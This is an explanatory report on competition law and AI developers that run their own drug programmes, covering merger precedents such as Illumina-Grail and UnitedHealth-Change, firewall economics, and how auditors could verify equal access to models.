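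A drug company's best reply is that the relevant market is smaller. If it needs a leading model with few biology safeguards, it may have only Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind to choose from, and it has to qualify for access to each. This argument is weak at present because Claude Opus 5.5 designs proteins nearly as well as Mythos 5.2 when its safeguards are off, and specialist models are also available. It would become strong if Mythos or GPT-Rosalind stayed well ahead for years.

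Although Anthropic sells no drugs, harm may be easier to prove in Europe than it first appears, because the *Android Auto* judgment lets an authority rely on likely effects in a market that does not exist yet. The customer must still show harm to competition, not just to itself. If Anthropic slowed one of 20 companies working on an arthritis drug, patients would probably lose little. But few companies work on LAMA2-related muscular dystrophy, so slowing one of them could leave patients with only Anthropic's drug to wait for.

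A developer would defend restrictions on biology by pointing to safety. *Android Auto* refers to the security of the platform itself, but a court would almost certainly consider the risk of a biological weapon too. It would probably ask whether the restriction went further than necessary. In *Hilti* (1991), a European court rejected a nail gun maker's claim that it had to keep competitors' nails off the market because they were unsafe. The court said that dealing with unsafe products was the authorities' responsibility, and Hilti had never complained to them. Anthropic is in a better position than Hilti because it set up its vetting programme with the US government. Its defence would be much weaker if it had approved other drug companies and kept only a direct competitor waiting, without a safety reason specific to that competitor.

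| Complaint | Customer's best argument | Developer's best argument | Likely result today |
|---|---|---|---|
| It refuses to sell us its best model | It built the model to sell and supplies other drug companies (*Android Auto*) | Close substitutes exist, and a company can usually choose its customers (*Trinko*) | Fails in both the EU and the US |
| Its chemists get a better version | It exempts itself from rules it applies to us (*Google Shopping*) | Someone has to test new models, and outsiders are a greater safety risk | Fails, but would be a serious claim in the EU against a dominant developer |
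| It charges us too much to compete | A margin squeeze is a separate abuse in the EU | AI is a small part of the cost of a drug | Fails for drugs; software companies have a better case in the EU |
| It used our data for its own drug | The Commission objected to the same thing at Amazon | It found the target independently | Fails under antitrust law; a contract or trade secret claim could succeed with proof |
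| It secretly weakened our answers | Microsoft broke the law by misleading Java developers | The answers were ordinary mistakes | Fails under antitrust law; laws against deception fit better |

If one developer became dominant, the European results for refusing to supply a model and for keeping better versions for internal use could change quickly. The American result for a plain refusal probably would not, because the Court ruled for Verizon in *Trinko* even though it assumed Verizon had a monopoly.

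## What happened when suppliers merged with their customers' rivals?

Antitrust cases about platforms usually begin after a platform has treated someone unfairly, but merger law lets the authorities act sooner. In the United States, Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids purchases that may substantially lessen competition, so the government has to show what the combined company would probably do. Several suppliers have tried to merge with a competitor of their customers, and the authorities had to predict how each would treat those customers afterwards.

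### Illumina and Grail

In September 2020 Illumina, which makes DNA sequencers, agreed to buy Grail, which was developing a blood test for many kinds of cancer at once. National Law Review's *In Reversal of ALJ, FTC Commissioners Order Illumina to Unwind GRAIL Deal* (2023) puts the price at $8 billion. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and the test looks for the few that come from a tumour. The United States has standard screening tests for only five types of cancer, and doctors find more than half of all cancers at a late stage, so a test that worked could be very valuable. Exact Sciences, Natera and several other companies were developing similar tests, and they depended on Illumina's machines.

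The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) challenged Illumina's purchase of Grail in March 2021. Illumina completed the purchase that August, although European rules barred it from doing so during the European Commission's review. An FTC administrative judge dismissed the American case in September 2022, but the FTC's commissioners unanimously overruled him the following spring and ordered Illumina to sell Grail. Illumina and Grail's *Petition for Review* (2023) reproduces the commissioners' opinion, which explains how Illumina could have held back Grail's competitors.

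Illumina could work out which customers threatened Grail. Customers told Illumina which products they intended to use, and a jump in a company's orders for chemicals could mean that the company was starting a clinical trial. Illumina already set different prices for different uses, so it could then charge that company more. It could also send a repair technician a week late, hold back new technology, or delay the agreements that customers needed to get regulatory approval for tests on its machines.

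Illumina could have done all this before it bought Grail, when it owned only 12% of the company, but the purchase gave it more to gain. Suppose, with invented figures, that Illumina earns $50 on the sequencing for every test anyone sells, and Grail earns another $300 on each of its own tests. A competitor then loses 100 sales because of late repairs. Half of those patients take Grail's test and the rest take none. Illumina earns $2,500 less from sequencing, while Grail earns $15,000 more. With a 12% stake, Illumina would receive $1,800 of Grail's gain and end up $700 worse off. As Grail's only owner, it would end up $12,500 better off. On these figures, harming the competitor is profitable for Illumina once it owns more than about 17% of Grail.

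The commissioners also looked at Illumina's past behavior. It had founded Grail and given it special prices, then ended the deeper discounts in 2017 when it gave up control. According to an internal document, this had "leveled the playing field" for other customers. Illumina also sold a different kind of cancer test, which helps doctors choose a treatment. A former vice president testified that before agreeing to support other companies' versions of that test, his team estimated how many sales Illumina would lose to them. This is good evidence that Illumina weighed its own sales when deciding whom to help, although the commissioners did not find that it had ever sabotaged one of Grail's competitors.

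The administrative judge thought that competing tests were too different from Grail's, and too far from launch, for Grail to take sales from them. The commissioners replied that the companies were already competing to develop the tests, and that the law protects this competition even before anyone has a product to sell. Exact Sciences launched its own multi-cancer test in September 2025, so at least one competitor was closer to market than the judge assumed. The commissioners' reasoning would also cover drug companies competing with an AI developer that has no medicine on sale.

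### The 12-year offer

Illumina tried to address these concerns with the Open Offer, a supply contract open to all its commercial cancer-testing customers in the United States until August 2033. Illumina promised not to raise prices faster than inflation, and to cut the cost of sequencing on its fastest machine by at least 43% by 2025. It published the offer on the day the FTC issued its complaint, and changed the offer during the trial. The commissioners found problems with nearly every part of it.

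| Illumina's promise | The commissioners' objection |
|---|---|
| Customers can buy at the same prices as Grail | Grail belongs to Illumina, so its "price" is only an entry in the company's accounts |
| They get the same service | A customer cannot tell whether a late repair was deliberate |
| They get the final details of a new product within five days of Grail | Grail could hear about the product much earlier, during its development |
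| A firewall protects their information | Illumina had dissolved Grail's board and made its own chief operating officer Grail's chief executive |
| An auditor checks compliance twice a year, and again if a customer has good grounds for complaint | Illumina decides whether the grounds are good enough, and some breaches leave nothing for an auditor to find |
| An arbitrator settles disputes | The process is slow, and neither side may reveal that it took place |

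The objection to secret arbitration is probably the strongest. Illumina had argued that it would not harm customers because doing so would damage its reputation, but under the offer a customer that won its case could not tell anyone. The objection about prices is weaker, because a limit on what competitors pay protects them whatever Grail pays. But some customers had been negotiating better terms before the merger, and without it prices might have fallen further.

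An executive at Guardant, another test developer, said that a customer that completed arbitration would still have lost time it could not recover, and might have lost the race against its competitors as a result. In announcing its decision, the FTC rejected Illumina's claim that the merger would save lives and said that competition among test developers would save more lives.

### What the offer was worth in court

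Illumina appealed to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In December 2023 the court found substantial evidence for the FTC's view of the harm, but it cancelled the order because the FTC had wrongly required Illumina to show that the Open Offer would restore competition to its pre-merger level. According to Justia's *Illumina v. FTC, No. 23-60167 (5th Cir. 2023)* (2023), the court held that the FTC should have considered the offer when deciding whether the merger was illegal, not afterwards as a possible remedy. Illumina had to show only that, with the offer in place, the merger was no longer likely to lessen competition substantially.

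Suppose a merger would delay competing tests by two years, and a supply contract would reduce the delay to one month. The contract would fail the FTC's standard because a month's delay is still worse than none, but it could meet the court's standard because a month's delay may not be substantial.

The FTC presented the ruling as support for its case. Truth on the Market's *FTC v. Illumina/Grail* (2024) objects that the FTC did not explain that the one point on which the court disagreed with it was central to Illumina's defence. Dubrow, Wu and colleagues, lawyers at McDermott Will & Emery, describe the ruling as a setback for the government's campaign to set a strict standard for mergers that companies defend with contracts. Both are right about the legal standard, but the commissioners found so many gaps in the Open Offer that they might have rejected it under the court's test too.

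Other companies have won in court after making similar promises. When AT&T bought the television company Time Warner, it offered other distributors arbitration over prices and promised not to black out channels during a dispute. An appeals court accepted in 2019 that this made harm less likely. Microsoft promised several competitors ten years of access to the game *Call of Duty* before it bought the game's publisher, Activision Blizzard, and the FTC failed to stop that deal in 2023. An AI developer that bought a drug company could therefore strengthen its defence by signing equal-access contracts with its customers before the trial. A general statement on its website would probably count for less because it would be harder to enforce.

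### How Europe forced a sale it had no power to order

Nobody tested the Open Offer under the new standard. Two days after the Fifth Circuit's ruling, Illumina said it would not appeal further and would give up Grail (Fortune, 2023). The European Commission had ordered Illumina to undo the purchase that October. Illumina completed the separation on 24 June 2024 by making Grail an independent public company (Illumina, 2024). The FTC then dismissed its case, leaving no final ruling on whether the merger was illegal.

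Ten weeks after the separation, the EU's highest court ruled that the European Commission never had the power to review the deal. *Illumina-Grail merger* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) explains that Grail had no revenue anywhere, so the purchase fell below the review thresholds of both the EU and its member countries. The Commission had invited national authorities to refer the case to it, but they could not refer a merger that they themselves had no power to examine. According to Mondaq, the ruling also freed Illumina from a €432 million fine for completing the purchase too early.

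Illumina therefore gave up Grail under an order that turned out to have no legal basis. It kept 14.5% of the company, according to Illumina (2024). For nearly four years, the test developers that used Illumina's machines had not known whether their main supplier would own one of their competitors.

### UnitedHealth and Change Healthcare

A federal court in Washington accepted a reassurance similar to one the FTC had rejected. UnitedHealth Group owns UnitedHealthcare, the largest commercial health insurer in the United States, and Optum, which sells software and other services to competing insurers. In January 2021 the group agreed to buy Change Healthcare for about $13 billion. Change runs the country's largest electronic network for sending claims from doctors and hospitals to insurers, and just over half of all commercial medical claims pass through it. The claims can reveal an insurer's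 negotiated discounts and how it decides what to pay.

The Justice Department sued to stop the purchase in February 2022. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2022) divides the government's main argument about data into four steps: Optum would gain new data about UnitedHealthcare's competitors, it would want to share what it learned with UnitedHealthcare, the competitors would fear this and innovate less, and competition would suffer. Judge Carl Nichols assumed that the first step was true, but found that the government had not proved the second or third and had not shown that any loss of innovation would be substantial.

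The judge relied heavily on how much money UnitedHealth stood to lose. Optum earned about $63 billion a year from outside customers, up to 40% of its revenue. Optum Insight, its software business, counted three of UnitedHealthcare's main competitors among its five largest outside customers. A manager testified that a breach of trust would put all the outside business at risk, because customers think of Optum as a single company.

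UnitedHealth also had a policy against sharing such information, in place since 2007, and in May 2022 it issued a more specific one for the Change deal. Its contracts protected customers' data and usually let customers audit the protections. The government objected that UnitedHealth could repeal its policies. Nichols called this "theoretically true" but thought a repeal unlikely, since the company had strong reasons to keep them.

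No witness knew of a case in which Optum had passed a competitor's data to UnitedHealthcare. This is weaker evidence than Judge Nichols made it sound, because many of the witnesses were UnitedHealth executives and few people would have known about a secret breach. The government's economist argued that customers would not leave over misuse they never discovered. Nichols rejected that as speculation, but the possibility of undetected misuse is a serious problem for any argument that relies on a supplier's reputation.

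The competitors' evidence was more convincing. The government called no insurer to testify that it would innovate less, and employees of Cigna, Aetna and Anthem said that their companies would keep innovating. People seldom admit that their company would compete less, but these witnesses had little reason to help UnitedHealth. The government also failed to measure how much of Change's data would be new to Optum, which already received similar information from most insurers. If the government had prepared better, the case might have been much closer.

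Nichols also rejected a claim that Optum would withhold new products from other insurers. Two of the products were still only concepts. Optum planned to test one of them with UnitedHealthcare first, and he accepted that such trials are normal and help a company find faults before a wider release. An AI developer could cite his reasoning to defend giving its own chemists early access to a model. However, Nichols also found that Optum had never sold other insurers a worse version of a product than UnitedHealthcare got.

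UnitedHealth had to sell ClaimsXten, Change's software for checking claims, because Optum sold a competing product. The investment firm TPG bought it for $2.2 billion, according to Applied Antitrust. The Justice Department appealed the ruling but dropped the appeal in March 2023, according to Law360's *UNITED STATES OF AMERICA et al v. UNITEDHEALTH GROUP INCORPORATED et al* (2022).

Nobody appears to have shown publicly that UnitedHealth has since broken its firewall. That is only weak evidence that the firewall works, because outsiders cannot see what information passes between UnitedHealthcare and Optum. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that the Justice Department had opened a new investigation into the company that covered the relationship between the two businesses.

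The best-known failure since the merger had a different cause, a cyberattack in February 2024. Criminals broke into Change's systems and stole data on about 190 million people. The attack disrupted payments to doctors, hospitals and pharmacies for weeks. Many customers could not switch quickly to another network, although a witness at the trial had called the market for such networks "extremely competitive".

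### Drug makers that bought pharmacy benefit managers

The closest older cases come from the drug industry. Merck bought Medco in 1993 for more than $6 billion, and Eli Lilly bought PCS Health Systems the next year for about $4 billion. Medco and PCS were pharmacy benefit managers, which negotiate prices and choose the drugs on a health plan's preferred list. Merck's competitors therefore had to offer their discounts to a company that Merck owned.

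Suppose Merck plans to offer a 30% discount on a cholesterol drug. If it learns from Medco that its competitor is offering only 20%, it can offer 21% and still win. The health plan loses nine percentage points of discount, and the competitor never learns why it lost. Drug makers might also find it easier to keep prices high if one of them could see what the others charged.

The FTC let both purchases stand but imposed orders on Lilly in 1995 and Merck in 1999. Each company had to keep competitors' bids, prices and discounts away from its own drug business. Its benefit manager also had to offer health plans a drug list open to all manufacturers, with an independent committee of doctors and pharmacists choosing the drugs. The list requirement addressed favouritism, since keeping bids and prices separate would not have stopped Medco from recommending Merck's drugs.

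The FTC did not announce its settlement with Merck until August 1998, nearly five years after Merck bought Medco. It said that Medco had favoured Merck's drugs since the purchase. There is no known public finding that either Merck or Lilly later broke its firewall. Lilly sold its benefit manager, PCS, for $1.5 billion in 1999, and Merck made Medco a separate company in 2003. The FTC's orders may have removed part of the reason for owning these businesses, although Lilly had probably also paid too much for PCS.

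Insurers and benefit managers have since merged on a larger scale, and premiums at competing insurers rose after one such merger in 2015.

### Chips, flights, rocket motors and drug factories

Nvidia agreed in 2020 to buy Arm for $40 billion. Nvidia's competitors license Arm's processor designs and discuss unreleased chips with its engineers. The FTC sued in December 2021, arguing that these competitors would share less with Arm if Nvidia owned it, which could slow the development of new chips even if Nvidia never misused their information. British and European authorities were also investigating, and Nvidia abandoned the deal in February 2022. But merger law did not stop Arm itself from competing with its customers. In July 2025 its chief executive said that Arm was investing in developing finished chips.

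Google bought ITA Software for $700 million in 2011. Travel sites such as Kayak and Orbitz used ITA's software to find flights and fares. The Justice Department allowed the purchase on the condition that Google continue licensing and improving the software for five years and keep the sites' information away from its own flight search service. Google launched the service within months. In 2018, after the conditions expired, it shut down a version of the software meant for smaller developers.

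In 2018 Northrop Grumman bought Orbital ATK, one of only two American makers of large solid rocket motors. The FTC required Northrop to supply competing missile makers on equal terms and to keep their information from its own missile teams. The Defense Department chose a compliance officer to monitor this. A year later Boeing withdrew from the competition to build America's new nuclear missiles. It said Northrop had been slow to agree on protections for Boeing's information and had an unbeatable cost advantage because it made its own motors. Northrop, the only remaining bidder, won a $13.3 billion contract in 2020. The FTC looked into Northrop's compliance but has not announced a violation.

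Boeing's complaint shows that a customer can lose even if its supplier keeps to equal terms. If a missile maker pays $100 for a motor that costs Northrop $80 to make, Northrop can bid $20 less without treating anyone unequally. The complaint does not prove that Northrop broke the order, and Boeing may have had other reasons to withdraw.

In December 2024 Novo Holdings, which controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, bought Catalent for $16.5 billion. Catalent makes medicines under contract, and its customers included Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk's main competitor in obesity drugs. Novo Nordisk then bought three of Catalent's factories for $11 billion to fill more of its own injection pens. Lilly had expressed concern, but the European Commission cleared the deal without conditions because customers had enough other manufacturers to choose from. The FTC did not try to stop it.

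| Deal | What customers needed | Sensitive information | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illumina–Grail | DNA sequencers | Orders and plans for new tests | The FTC rejected a 12-year supply offer; an appeals court said it had used too strict a test | Illumina gave up Grail in 2024 |
| UnitedHealth–Change | A network for medical claims | Insurers' discounts and payment rules | Sale of ClaimsXten; the court relied on UnitedHealth's own firewall | Completed in 2022 |
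| Merck–Medco and Lilly–PCS | A place on health plans' drug lists | Competitors' prices and discounts | Firewalls, open drug lists and independent committees | Allowed, but both drug makers later gave up the businesses |
| Nvidia–Arm | Processor designs | Plans for unreleased chips | None agreed | Abandoned in 2022 |
| Google–ITA | Flight search software | Travel sites' plans and use of the software | Five years of licences and a firewall | Completed in 2011 |
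| Northrop–Orbital ATK | Rocket motors | Missile designs and bids | Equal supply, a firewall and a compliance officer | Completed in 2018; Boeing later complained |
| Novo Holdings–Catalent | Factories that fill and pack medicines | Production plans and volumes | None required | Completed in 2024 |

### How well the cases fit AI developers

Merger law applies only when a company acquires another business or part of one. Anthropic needed no approval to open a biology laboratory or start drug programmes, and Alphabet created Isomorphic Labs from its own staff. A drug company that pays to use Claude or Gemini may worry about these programmes as much as Grail's competitors worried about Illumina, but it has no merger to challenge.

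Small purchases often escape review as well. In the United States, companies must generally notify the authorities of deals worth more than about $134 million. Below about $535 million, however, the rule applies only if both companies are large enough, and a start-up with little revenue and under about $27 million in assets usually isn't. Anthropic's $400 million purchase of Coefficient Bio may not have required notification, depending on what Coefficient owned. The purchase of Mithril, a one-person company, probably fell below the limits. The FTC can challenge a merger that didn't require notification, even after it is complete, but it has to learn about the merger first. Anthropic did not disclose the Mithril deal for about three months.

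The European Commission has had less power over such deals since the Grail ruling. Squire Patton Boggs' *Illumina/Grail* calls the ruling a significant blow to the Commission's attempt to review "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a small one that might have become a competitor. Some countries can get around this by calling in certain deals below their normal thresholds and referring them to the Commission. Italy did so in 2024 with Nvidia's purchase of the AI software company Run:ai, which the Commission approved.

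If an AI developer bought a large drugmaker, as Kliphuis of Sofinnova expects in 2027, the authorities would almost certainly review the deal. The developer's best argument would be that customers have alternatives. Illumina was the only practical supplier for its customers, and a company that changed sequencers would have had to redo much of the work behind its test. A drug company can move most of its research from Claude to GPT or an open-weight model far more easily, unless it has prepared evidence for the regulator that a specific model is reliable.

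An AI developer would have a harder time than Illumina or Optum answering concerns about customers' data. The FTC worried that Illumina could infer a customer's progress from its orders for chemicals, whereas a drug company may send an AI developer the molecule itself. Optum's data was also detailed, but it described how insurers already paid claims. An insurer can change its rules if a competitor copies them, but a drug company has no similar remedy once a competitor has patented its molecule.

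Anthropic's finances look more like UnitedHealth's than Illumina's. Illumina expected its largest future profits to come from cancer tests, while Anthropic earns most of its money from selling models to outside customers, though that could change if it owned a successful drug. Alphabet's incentive to harm Isomorphic's competitors depends on how much of Isomorphic it still owns, because a larger stake would give it more of the gain.

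A court would also look at the developer's past conduct. UnitedHealth could say that it had never sold its competitors a worse version of a product, but Anthropic would have to explain Fable 5's hidden limit on AI development, even though the limit did not apply to drug research.

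## Do firewalls and equal-access promises work?

Illumina offered its customers a firewall and an equal-access commitment, a promise to supply rivals on the same terms as the supplier's own business. The FTC's commissioners found gaps in both. An AI developer could write better versions, but some economists doubt that firewalls help the public even when they work.

### What a leak does to research

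Hughes and Kao (2001), in *Vertical Integration and Proprietary Information Transfers*, model a supplier that merges with one of its customers and shares the other customers' private information with it. The other customers expect this, so the supplier has to charge them less to keep their business. A firewall would remove the reason for the discount. Hughes and Kao conclude that banning such transfers, as American authorities often do before approving a merger, may leave consumers worse off. But the private information in their model is about demand, and a lower price for Claude would hardly compensate a drug company for losing a drug target.

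*Vertical Integration and R&D Information Flow* (Milliou, 2004) models leaks of a customer's research to its supplier's competing business. The customer does less research because a competitor will share the benefit, while the supplier's business does more because it can build on what it learns. In this model, a firewall makes society worse off unless the leaks carry a lot of useful knowledge, the products are close substitutes and research is very expensive.

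Two companies working on the same drug target probably meet all of these conditions. A customer working on obesity and a developer working on muscular dystrophy do not, because their drugs are not substitutes. If the developer learned from the customer's failed experiment that blocking a certain protein damages the liver, it could avoid that protein, and the customer would lose almost nothing. But the companies in Milliou's model do research to cut their production costs, so the model fits a race for a patent only loosely.

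In both models, the customer keeps buying from a supplier it distrusts. In *Vertical Integration, Information and Foreclosure*, Allain, Chambolle and Rey (2011) allow the customer to leave. Suppose, with invented figures, that a discovery is worth $100 million to a drug company if no one copies it, but only $30 million each to the company and a competitor if the competitor does. One AI supplier owns the competitor, and there is a 50% chance that the supplier will copy what the drug company tells it. Using that supplier leaves the drug company with $65 million on average. The supplier expects to gain $15 million from copying, so it can offer a discount of up to $15 million, which would raise the drug company's average to at most $80 million.

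An independent supplier can therefore charge nearly $20 million more than its costs and still win the customer. If the drug company trusted both suppliers equally, competition between them would remove that margin. Nobody copies anything in this example, but the discovery is worth $80 million to the drug company instead of $100 million, so the company does less research. A firewall that customers believed in would solve the problem without hurting the competitor's research, because the competitor was never going to see the data.

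Whether a firewall is worthwhile therefore depends partly on what customers would do without one. If they keep sharing information, leaks do harm but also spread useful knowledge, and a firewall stops both. If they leave or hold back their best work, little useful knowledge can leak. Allain and colleagues give the example of the Alon group, which in 2003 was bidding for the Israeli supermarket chain Blue Square against a company partly owned by Bank Leumi. Alon's chief executive later complained that fear of leaks had kept the group from borrowing from Leumi, which left it dependent on Israel's other main bank.

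Most large drug companies still buy Claude, but The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* reported in December 2026 that many businesses are wary of trusting the main AI developers with their data. Holding back data can also make the supplier's product worse. Makers of satellite navigation devices used to tell the map company Tele Atlas about planned features, partly to encourage it to improve its maps. When their competitor TomTom was buying Tele Atlas in 2008, the device makers told the European Commission they feared TomTom would see those plans.

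Allain and colleagues also argue that an integrated supplier has less reason than an independent one to build a good firewall, since customers' fear weakens its competitors. This applies less to Anthropic than to the supplier in their model, which makes no profit from customers and so loses nothing when they leave. The independent supplier's extra margin also depends on customers having few alternatives. A drug company that distrusts Anthropic can use GPT or an open-weight model, so it should not have to pay much more, though that could change if OpenAI also acquired an interest in drugs.

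The theory has some experimental support. In *Vertical integration as a source of hold-up*, Allain, Chambolle and colleagues tested a related model in the laboratory and confirmed that integration left the rival exposed to exploitation by suppliers. Integration also made participants depart more from the theory's predictions, which the researchers attribute to limited reasoning and concern for other players.

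### Designing a firewall

Suppose a drug company asks a model to review its ranked list of 40 drug targets, with notes on why it rejected 28 of them. The Column Group's new company, Pleiades, has used Claude in a similar way. Suppose also that the model's developer has its own drug team. The table shows where in the developer's business that team might learn of the list, and gives a rule for each point.

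| Where the list goes | Rule | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt and any stored copy | The drug team has separate managers and computer accounts, and a log records everyone who opens customer files | An administrator with broad access could read the list |
| Safety review | Reviewers never work on drug projects | A reviewer may remember the top three targets |
| Usage statistics | The drug team gets no figures that could identify a customer | A broad trend may still show which diseases are popular |
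| The engineer helping the customer | The engineer waits two years before joining the drug team | Colleagues talk over lunch |
| A model trained on the list | Only that customer can use the model | Someone may reuse the data to train another model |
| Senior managers | Nobody who approves drug projects gets reports on customers' research | The chief executive is responsible for both businesses |

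The rule on usage statistics needs a precise definition of a group. In 2020 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon employees had looked at sales data for a car-boot organiser while developing Amazon's own version, although company policy banned the use of individual sellers' data. Amazon treated figures covering two or more sellers as aggregate data, but one seller accounted for nearly all the organiser's sales. An AI developer could require at least ten customers in each group, with none responsible for more than a quarter of the requests. There might never be ten customers working on LAMA2-related muscular dystrophy, so the drug team would get no figures for it.

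A two-year wait for engineers is reasonable because patent applications usually become public only 18 months after filing, and a company may not file until long after it chooses a target. The rule should also cover visiting researchers, who could carry information in either direction. According to 龙, Anthropic is openly recruiting them.

Training a model on the list is riskier than storing it, because deleting the file does not remove what the model has learned from it. If the developer used the list to improve its general model, giving everyone equal access to that model would make the leak worse.

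Grant applications need protection too. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026) describes an Anthropic programme that gives researchers studying rare genetic diseases $50,000 each in Claude credits. Half of the programme is for clinical drug development. Applicants presumably describe unpublished plans in the same broad field as Anthropic's own drug programmes, so Anthropic's drug scientists should not read applications from potential competitors.

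A firewall that blocked all communication between Anthropic's drug team and its engineers would defeat the company's stated purpose in developing drugs. Udinmwen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, quotes the company as saying that the best way to find bottlenecks is to "get deeply involved in real drug programs". But the engineers need to hear only about the drug team's own work. The team can report every fault it finds in Claude to the engineers, who can warn customers, while the firewall stops customers' secrets from reaching the team.

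### Detecting a breach and making it costly

An outside monitor could check the logs and compare the drug team's targets with customers' targets. The monitor should answer to a regulator or to the customers, even if the developer pays. Cryptographic methods can find the entries two lists share without revealing the rest, which would limit what the monitor could leak.

A match between the developer's drug targets and its customers' would not prove a breach. If customers together study 1,000 of 4,000 plausible targets and the developer picks ten at random, two or three will match on average. The monitor would need to know when the drug team first considered the target and why. A dated record of how each project began would show this, and would also help an honest developer defend itself. If the record began a week after a customer's target list arrived, the monitor could check who had opened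 the list.

The customer could also plant a false entry, such as an unpromising protein with invented results that make it look good. If the developer's chemists then ordered materials to study that protein, the customer would have strong evidence that they had seen the list. A lack of reaction would prove little, since the chemists might have seen the list and recognised the protein as a poor choice.

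*Vertical Integration as a Source of Hold-up* (Allain, Chambolle and Rey, 2015) shows that compensation fails to deter a supplier if the amount, multiplied by the chance of detection, is less than the supplier's gain. If a stolen drug target is worth $40 million to an AI developer and the chance of detection is 5%, the compensation would have to exceed $800 million. If a monitor raised the chance of detection to 50%, it would have to exceed $80 million.

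Courts often limit compensation to the customer's actual loss. If that loss is $60 million, the chance of detection has to be above two-thirds to deter misuse. Standard contracts that cap damages at a year's fees deter far less. The contract could instead give the customer any drug that the developer based on its data, which would remove most of the gain without anyone having to work out what the target was worth. But the customer would still have to prove where the idea came from.

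### What equal access would require

Equal access can fail even if the firewall is perfect, because the developer's own drug team can benefit from a better model than customers get without knowing anything about those customers.

| What must be equal | A possible rule | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The drug team uses the same version, through the same interface as customers | It gives its chemists extra tools that make the model more useful |
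| Release date | The team starts using a model on drug projects when approved customers can | It describes months of drug work as testing |
| Safeguards | Everyone applies for looser safeguards on the same terms and gets a decision within 30 days | It keeps asking a rival for more documents |
| Price | No customer pays more than a published maximum | It charges customers for help that the drug team gets free |
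| Capacity | In a shortage, everyone's allowance falls by the same percentage | It gives its own team a much larger allowance to begin with |

The price rule sets a maximum because, as with Illumina and Grail, a price that a company charges itself means little. The safeguards rule would still let a developer refuse a dangerous applicant, but the developer would have to give a reason. The monitor could then compare that reason with how the developer treated similar companies.

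From 2005, BT, which owned most of Britain's telephone lines, had to sell certain services to competitors on the same timescales, at the same prices and through the same systems as its own retail business. The requirement to use the same systems is the most useful part for AI, because if Anthropic's chemists had to use the customers' version of Claude, they would notice its faults and want them fixed.

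### How an auditor could test it

An auditor could send the same requests through a customer's account and the drug team's account at the same time. For each pair, the auditor would record which model answered, how long it took and whether a safeguard blocked the request. Models often answer the same question differently each time, so one bad answer would be weak evidence of unequal treatment. If safeguards blocked 10% of the customer's requests but only 5% of the drug team's, the auditor would need about 435 requests from each account to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The test would cost little because it doesn't require making any molecules.

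Comparing the quality of the answers is harder. A drug company could give the auditor unpublished results from abandoned projects. The auditor could then use each account to ask for predictions of how a molecule behaved, and check them against the results. These questions would reveal some of the company's failures to the developer, so the company should choose projects that no longer matter to it. The auditor should also send its requests from ordinary customer accounts at unpredictable times, because a developer that recognised an auditor could treat it unusually well. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in a similar way, because their software recognised the test conditions.

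Sending matched requests through the drug team's official account and a customer's account cannot detect the use of an unreleased model. Both accounts could give exactly the same answers while the team's chemists did their real work on a newer model that customers could not use. This test would have missed Anthropic's early use of Mythos 5 to design proteins.

To find such use, the auditor would need a list of every model the drug team could open and a record of the computing power the team used. Suppose the team's projects used 12,500 hours of chip time, but the team officially accounted for only 2,000. The auditor could ask what the other 10,500 hours were for. Some might have been spent running ordinary simulation software, so the auditor would also need to understand the science.

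The contract would also have to specify what happens when the developer considers a new model too dangerous to sell. Letting only the developer's drug team use it gives that team an advantage, while keeping it from everyone could delay a treatment. A reasonable compromise might let the team use the model for 30 days to find faults, then require it to stop unless vetted competitors could use the model too. The team could still keep any promising molecules it found during those 30 days, unless the contract also barred it from testing the model on live projects.

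### Have companies kept similar promises?

The FTC (2017) reviewed 89 of its merger orders from 2006 to 2012 and found that those addressing vertical mergers had achieved their goals. Staff studied 50 of the orders in depth and interviewed nearly 200 businesses. But only four of the 89 orders involved vertical mergers, according to Hughes Hubbard's *FTC issues report confirming the effectiveness of its own merger remedies*. Four successes are weak evidence that such orders work reliably, because even if they worked only 70% of the time, all four would succeed about one time in four.

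The FTC was also judging its own work. MLex's *FTC merger remedies study provokes plenty of debate* (2017) commented that the favourable results "surely surprised no one". Interviews are a good way to learn whether customers received supplies on time, but not whether a competitor secretly read their files. All 89 orders were settlements that the FTC could enforce, which makes them a stronger guarantee than a promise on a company's website.

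Other promises have held up less well. The US Justice Department allowed the concert promoter Live Nation to merge with Ticketmaster in 2010 on condition that it did not punish venues for using other ticket sellers. In 2019 the department said Live Nation had repeatedly broken this condition over several years. Live Nation disagreed but accepted a longer and stricter order. In Britain, the telecoms regulator fined BT £42 million in 2017 for breaking rules on late installations and so paying competitors too little compensation. It took years to establish these breaches, even though venues know when someone threatens them and telephone companies know when a line is late. A drug company would have much less evidence that an AI developer had broken its promise.

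### What the developers have promised

Anthropic does not appear to have published a firewall policy separating its drug team from the employees who handle customers' data. Its standard confidentiality clause restricts how the company may use that data, but does not specify which employees must be kept apart. Anthropic presented both its partnerships with six drug developers and its own drug programmes as work by its life sciences team. Customers therefore have reason to ask whether the same scientists do both, although this does not show that they do.

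According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Anthropic executives have offered the reassurance that focusing on rare and neglected diseases lets the company avoid competing directly with its pharmaceutical customers. This describes Anthropic's strategy, which has already changed once. In October 2025, TipRanks' *Anthropic’s Claude enters pharma labs as AI push speeds up drug work* contrasted Anthropic with Isomorphic, which was developing its own drugs, and said that Anthropic wanted to help scientists, not replace them. Eight months later, Anthropic announced its own drug programmes.

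It is also unclear what Anthropic would do with a successful drug. According to The Verge, Kauderer-Abrams did not address this when he announced the programmes. If Anthropic licensed a drug to one of its customers for royalties, it would have a reason to favour that customer over the others, and the firewall would have to cover the new partner too.

Some of Anthropic's technical protections reduce the need for trust. ASCO AI in Oncology notes that Claude Science leaves a laboratory's data sets on the laboratory's own computers, although Claude still has to receive whatever it needs to answer a question. Anthropic's product page *발견에서 실제 적용까지* ("From discovery to practical application") tells drug companies that they can handle proprietary compounds "with confidence". Anthropic published the page before announcing its drug programmes, so it could not have addressed the conflict they created.

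OpenAI's business terms already bar it from using customers' content to develop a drug, and it has no known drug team that a firewall could separate from its other staff. It does not appear to have promised that, if it takes royalties or shares in a customer's drug, it will create a firewall or give that customer's competitors the same models.

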